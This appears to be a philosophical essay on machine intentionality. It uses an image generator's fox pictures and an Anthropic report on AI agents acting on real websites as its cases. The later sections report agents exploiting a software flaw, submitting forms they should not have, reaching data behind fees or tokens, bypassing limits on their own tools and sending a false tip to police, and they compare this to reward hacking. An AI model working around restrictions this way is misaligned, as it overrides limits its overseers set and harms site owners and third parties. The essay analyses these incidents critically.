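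She can also form intentions after seeing the results. Intentism (2025), the website of an art movement that defends the role of artists' intentions, describes an artist as having a "macro intention" and many "micro intentions", which may change the larger plan as the work goes on. The movement's members say that chance often matters in photography, and that much of a photographer's intention goes into the editing. Similarly, if the woman tries four seeds and picks the third picture because of the farmhouse, she intends to send a card with a farmhouse on it, but she didn't intend a farmhouse to appear when she typed the prompt.

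### Dice, kilns and painters

A man who rolls a die to decide who washes up wants a number from one to six. If he rolls a four, he has what he wanted, so he has no reason to say that the result went beyond his intention.

In a wood-fired kiln, flames carry ash onto the pots, where it melts into streaks of glaze. The potter knows what kinds of marks to expect and arranges the pots to catch the ash, but she can't predict where each streak will run. She keeps the pots she likes and throws the others away. The results are partly planned and often beautiful, and we can explain them without attributing intentions to the kiln.

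Someone who commissions a painting of a fox in snow also leaves nearly everything open, but the painter decides those details. If the client asks why the fox is looking back, the painter might answer that it has heard a dog. Anscombe's question "Why?" therefore has an answer even for details the client never considered.

The image generator is like the kiln in that the farmhouse appears with one grid of static and not with another. But ash doesn't settle into the shape of a farmhouse with smoke rising from its chimney and tracks leading back to the yard. The comparison doesn't explain why the details in the picture fit together as they would in a painting.

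Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, offer an explanation that doesn't credit the generator with a painter's intentions. They distinguish "purposeful" behaviour, which they attribute to people, from "purpose-structured" behaviour, which bears the marks of other people's purposes. A town's stop signs bear such marks because someone arranged them to prevent crashes. Suppose an AI system learns from traffic data and designs a sensible arrangement of signs for another town. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo would say that the system has derived intentionality and produces further things that have it. Similarly, the fox may look back because many painters and photographers had reasons for choosing that pose, and the network learned from their pictures.

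Generated details look deliberate because the generator learned them from people's pictures. This doesn't prove that the generator has no purposes, since people also learn poses from other people's pictures. But a painter can abandon a pose that doesn't suit the picture, while an image generator working alone follows its fixed schedule to the end.

### Intention in the work

Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee distinguish *intendere*, the process of intending, from *intentio*, the intention that a finished work embodies, and judge art only by the latter. They hold that a work is artistic to the extent that people recognise an artistic intent in it. They call this intentionality "unintentional" because it requires no human intervention. If people who see the fox looking back agree that the picture expresses homesickness, then by their account the picture has that intent, although no one felt homesick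 while making it.

Chiodo (2024), in *What AI “art” can teach us about art*, argues that the process matters as well. One example is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that Christie's sold for $432,500 in 2018. The art group Obvious made it with a generative adversarial network trained on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 19th centuries. Obvious says the artist chooses the theme, selects the training pictures and adjusts the program, while the network does more and more of the visual creation. Chiodo points out that people who make step-counting apps also choose a theme, select data and adjust a program. Shaping the object is more distinctive of art, and Obvious handed that part over to the network.

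Chiodo also considers a perfect copy of Picasso's *La Celestina*. If only the finished work counted, the copy would be as much a work of art as the original. Chiodo expects people to reject this conclusion, but Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee could accept it, because they are interested in aesthetic value and the two paintings look the same.

The same conclusion is harder to accept about intentions. One person may copy the painting to learn from Picasso and another to cheat a buyer. Even if the canvases are indistinguishable, we can tell the student from the forger by finding out what each planned to do. Someone who locates intention only in the work cannot make this distinction. The notion may be useful for art criticism, but we can't use it to find out what an artist or a machine was trying to do.

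### Intention shared with a machine

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo locate the intention in a person but allow a machine to take part in forming it. Their term "midtended" combines "intended", for what comes from within a person, and "extended", for thinking that uses things outside the person. In one of their examples, a conference speaker is saying that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too "abstruse", a word that a colleague suggests. The speaker accepts the word, finishes the sentence with it and makes the opinion his own. A program that suggests words could do what the colleague does.

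By their definition, midtension takes place when a generative system's contributions become part of a person's intentional making of a product, and the person keeps some sense of being the product's author. The person has to adopt what the system produces, and working alongside it isn't enough.

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also classify how deeply the two processes mix. At the shallowest level, "conversation", people and machines exchange finished products or large parts of them, such as paragraphs. Midtension begins when the machine contributes single words, notes or pen strokes. At the deepest level, "introtension", the machine would intervene in the body or the brain. A separate scale, "width", measures how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written.

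On this account, the woman's fox is not midtended. She sent a request and received a complete picture, an exchange that Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class as conversation. They compare such exchanges to asking a landlord for renovations and letting him choose the paint. The fox could have been midtended if a program had proposed each next line as she drew, and she had kept some lines and redrawn others.

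The notion describes co-writing and code completion better than "preter-intentional" does, because it specifies what the person must do with the machine's contribution. But it doesn't cover the ordinary use of image generators, or agents that work unsupervised. It also relies on a sense of authorship that can mislead people. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who hesitates over the wine list until his AI glasses whisper the name of a white wine. It suits his taste and the meal, so he orders it as though he had thought of it himself. The glasses recommended it over two equally suitable wines because its producer had paid for the recommendation.

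Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo recognise this danger and warn of an "intention economy", in which companies sell influence over what people decide. They conclude that a sense of authorship doesn't guarantee that a product is fully authentic. But if the diner's choice counts as midtended, a person can meet the definition even when an advertiser has steered him. Calling the choice midtended means that the machine helped to form his intention, but doesn't specify whose interests that intention serves.

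### Four foxes and a blocked website

From four seeds, the woman gets a sleeping fox, a leaping fox, the fox with the farmhouse and a fox drinking from a stream. We can compare these results with a case in which AI agents did things their developers did not want.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what Claude models did on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The models exploited a software flaw, submitted forms they should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on one of their own tools. Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world effects, and considers them much less severe than the incidents it had reported in July and September.

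According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when a model could not finish a task as given, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The table applies the main notions to both cases.

| Notion | Four foxes from one prompt | Agents on real websites |
|---|---|---|
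| Intentional stance (Dennett) | A desire to supply a fox in snow fits all four pictures but predicts none of the differences | A desire to finish the task predicts that a blocked agent will look for another way |
| Derived intentionality (Searle) | The pictures are of foxes only because people take them that way | The agents' goals are goals only in the eyes of the people who train, use and interpret them |
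| Function and risk (Johnson) | The system turns prompts into pictures, as its makers designed it to | The developers took a risk by giving the agents access to live websites |
| Composite intentionality (Verbeek) | The broad sense applies, but it is unclear what world the generator is directed at | The narrow sense also fits, because the agent responds to the site and a person reads the result |
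| Weak Neutrality Thesis (Peterson and Spahn) | The generator is not an agent, though its picture can affect how we judge the card | The models bear no blame, but what they did affects how we judge the company's decisions |
| Preter-intentionality (Redaelli) | The farmhouse goes beyond what the user intended | The workarounds and the mistaken forms all go beyond what people intended |
| Unintentional intentionality (Terzidis, Fabrocini and Lee) | Each picture has whatever artistic intent viewers agree they find in it | The notion is meant for art, and would judge a message by how it reads |
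| Midtended cognition (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo) | It does not apply, because the user only received finished pictures | It does not apply, because nobody adopted the agents' steps as their own |
| **Does a goal explain more than "beyond our intentions"?** | No, because the differences come from the seeds | Yes, for the workarounds, and a false belief helps to explain some of the other actions |

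Calling the workarounds preter-intentional gives us no reason to expect one unwanted action over another. A blocked agent might open an unrelated page, write a poem or repeat the same failed step, and each would go beyond its users' intentions. If we suppose instead that the agent wants to finish its task, we can predict that it will look for another way to get the result, mainly when something is in its way, and stop once it has succeeded.

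The intentional stance also distinguishes between cases where the behaviour looks the same. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form. Search Engine Journal reports that it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. This suggests that the model was trying to follow the instruction but had a false belief about the website. A model that works around a fee may have accurate beliefs about the site. Developers could help with the first problem, but not the second, by making the last step of a form easier to recognise.

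Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police is harder to interpret. The model was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was about an unsolved killing. It used the page's form to report that the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, but says this view may change.

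If Anthropic is right, the model intended to fill in a form but not to mislead the police. Someone judging by the text alone would conclude that its author intended either to report what they had witnessed or to lie. The police department had good reason to object that the tip presented invented information as if it came from someone who knew something about the killing. That objection is about the message's effect, so it holds whatever the model intended.

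### Goals or habits

A critic might say that the agents have no goal and are merely repeating what worked in training. One way to test this is to run the same task many times with different seeds, as the woman did with the fox pictures, and see what stays the same. Her four pictures all have a fox and snow because she asked for them. If the agents usually get past the restriction, their behavior has a constant feature that nobody asked for.

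That alone would not establish a goal. All four of her foxes might be red, although she never mentioned a colour and arctic foxes are white. Most of the foxes in the training pictures were probably red, which would explain the result without supposing that the generator wants red foxes. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the agents reached the same result by different means in different runs, especially if they dropped a method as soon as it stopped working.

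The published cases suggest this tendency, since the models got past different obstacles in different ways. But the cases are a selection of things that went wrong. To judge how strong the tendency is, we would also need to know how often the models stopped when they met an obstacle or reported it.

Asking the models would not settle the matter. The Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning that a model's own explanations are not enough to establish its motives reliably. It also compares the workarounds to reward hacking, in which a model meets the formal test of success but defeats the purpose of the task.

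The goal might therefore be to finish the task or to score well. Developers could test which, much as Højmark and colleagues did, by telling the model it will get full marks for reporting a blocked page and stopping there. The model should then stop if its goal is to score well, but keep looking for a way through if its goal is to finish the task.

Anthropic itself explains some of its models' conduct by what they were pursuing. In assessing the more serious incidents, it identified "recklessness", defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also found "biased reasoning", a tendency by Claude to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Recklessness is roughly a fault in the model's aims and biased reasoning a fault in its beliefs, so Anthropic is using the intentional stance to classify its models' failures.

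Anthropic has also begun to act on this kind of explanation. According to the Russian report, it is revising its training environments so that models don't get rewarded for bypassing restrictions. If the workarounds become rarer on websites not used in the new training, that will be some evidence that the models had a general tendency to put finishing the task first. If they become rarer only in situations like those in the training, the critic's talk of habits will look more accurate.
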